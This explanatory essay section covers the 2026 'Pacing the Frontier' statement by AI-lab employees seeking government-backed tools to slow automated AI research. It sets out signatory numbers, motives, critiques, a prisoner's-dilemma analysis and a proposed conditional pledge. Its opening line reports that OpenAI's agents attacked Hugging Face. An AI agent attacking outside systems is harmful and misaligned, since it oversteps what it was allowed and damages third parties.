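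### Signing the letter and carrying on

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 1,224 by the next day, and more than 1,300 by September. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki of OpenAI, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement.

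The statement warns that AI's abilities could soon grow faster than people's capacity to understand or control the systems. It asks the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI research. It does not ask any company to slow down now. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the option to slow down later, because a company that did so alone might fall behind less cautious rivals.

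The signatories are a small part of the workforce. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz quotes an early count in which 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's had signed, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. He notes that the share was much higher among the best-known researchers.

Their reasons varied, judging by the comments in *Pacing the Frontier*, a launch-day copy by akrolsmir (2026). Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" that no actor was willing to leave on its own. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his own company was making catastrophe more likely. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, another AI company, feared that a badly designed slowdown would put AI in a few hands, and wanted people to start designing a better one before a crisis.

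Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, thought the statement was far too mild. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once. The engineers wouldn't begin a joint statement by saying that the bridge could greatly improve people's commutes. Mowshowitz replied that the cautious wording allowed so many senior people to sign.

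Someone can sign the statement and keep building without contradicting it, because its only request is for tools. A fisherman can likewise support a catch limit and keep fishing if others would take whatever he left. On 28 August, a month after the statement, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. This didn't break any promise in the statement, which required little.

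The comparison with fishing works less well for someone who thinks the work might kill everyone. A fisherman who stops alone loses income and saves few fish. A researcher who thinks there is a 10 percent chance of extinction needs a much better reason to continue, even if their work adds only slightly to the danger. Someone who tests models for deception has a stronger reason than someone who makes them more capable. A chief executive has the weakest reason, because they can delay a training run and, as Anthropic's waiting period shows, impose some restraint without a treaty.

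Consistency also depends on what the signatories would do if their rivals agreed to stop. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players who each do better by racing even if the others hold back. If the companies would in fact race in that case, they will need inspections and penalties as well as a promise. If they would hold back whenever the others did, as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, they could start organising an agreement themselves. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote when he signed that he wanted companies to begin designing such mechanisms before the government got involved. A September document published by the New York State Assembly (2026) called on the companies to negotiate a pacing framework immediately and let third parties verify it.

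Employees could show which preference they have by making a conditional pledge. For example, researchers could promise to stop training more capable models once 60 percent of the people doing this work at each of the four largest developers had made the same promise. Nobody would have to stop alone, so a researcher who believes the work continues only because of the race would have little reason to refuse. The researchers would need legal advice first, since an OpenAI signatory, Geoff Penington, has warned that a coordinated slowdown could raise problems under competition law. They would also have to decide whether to include Chinese companies.
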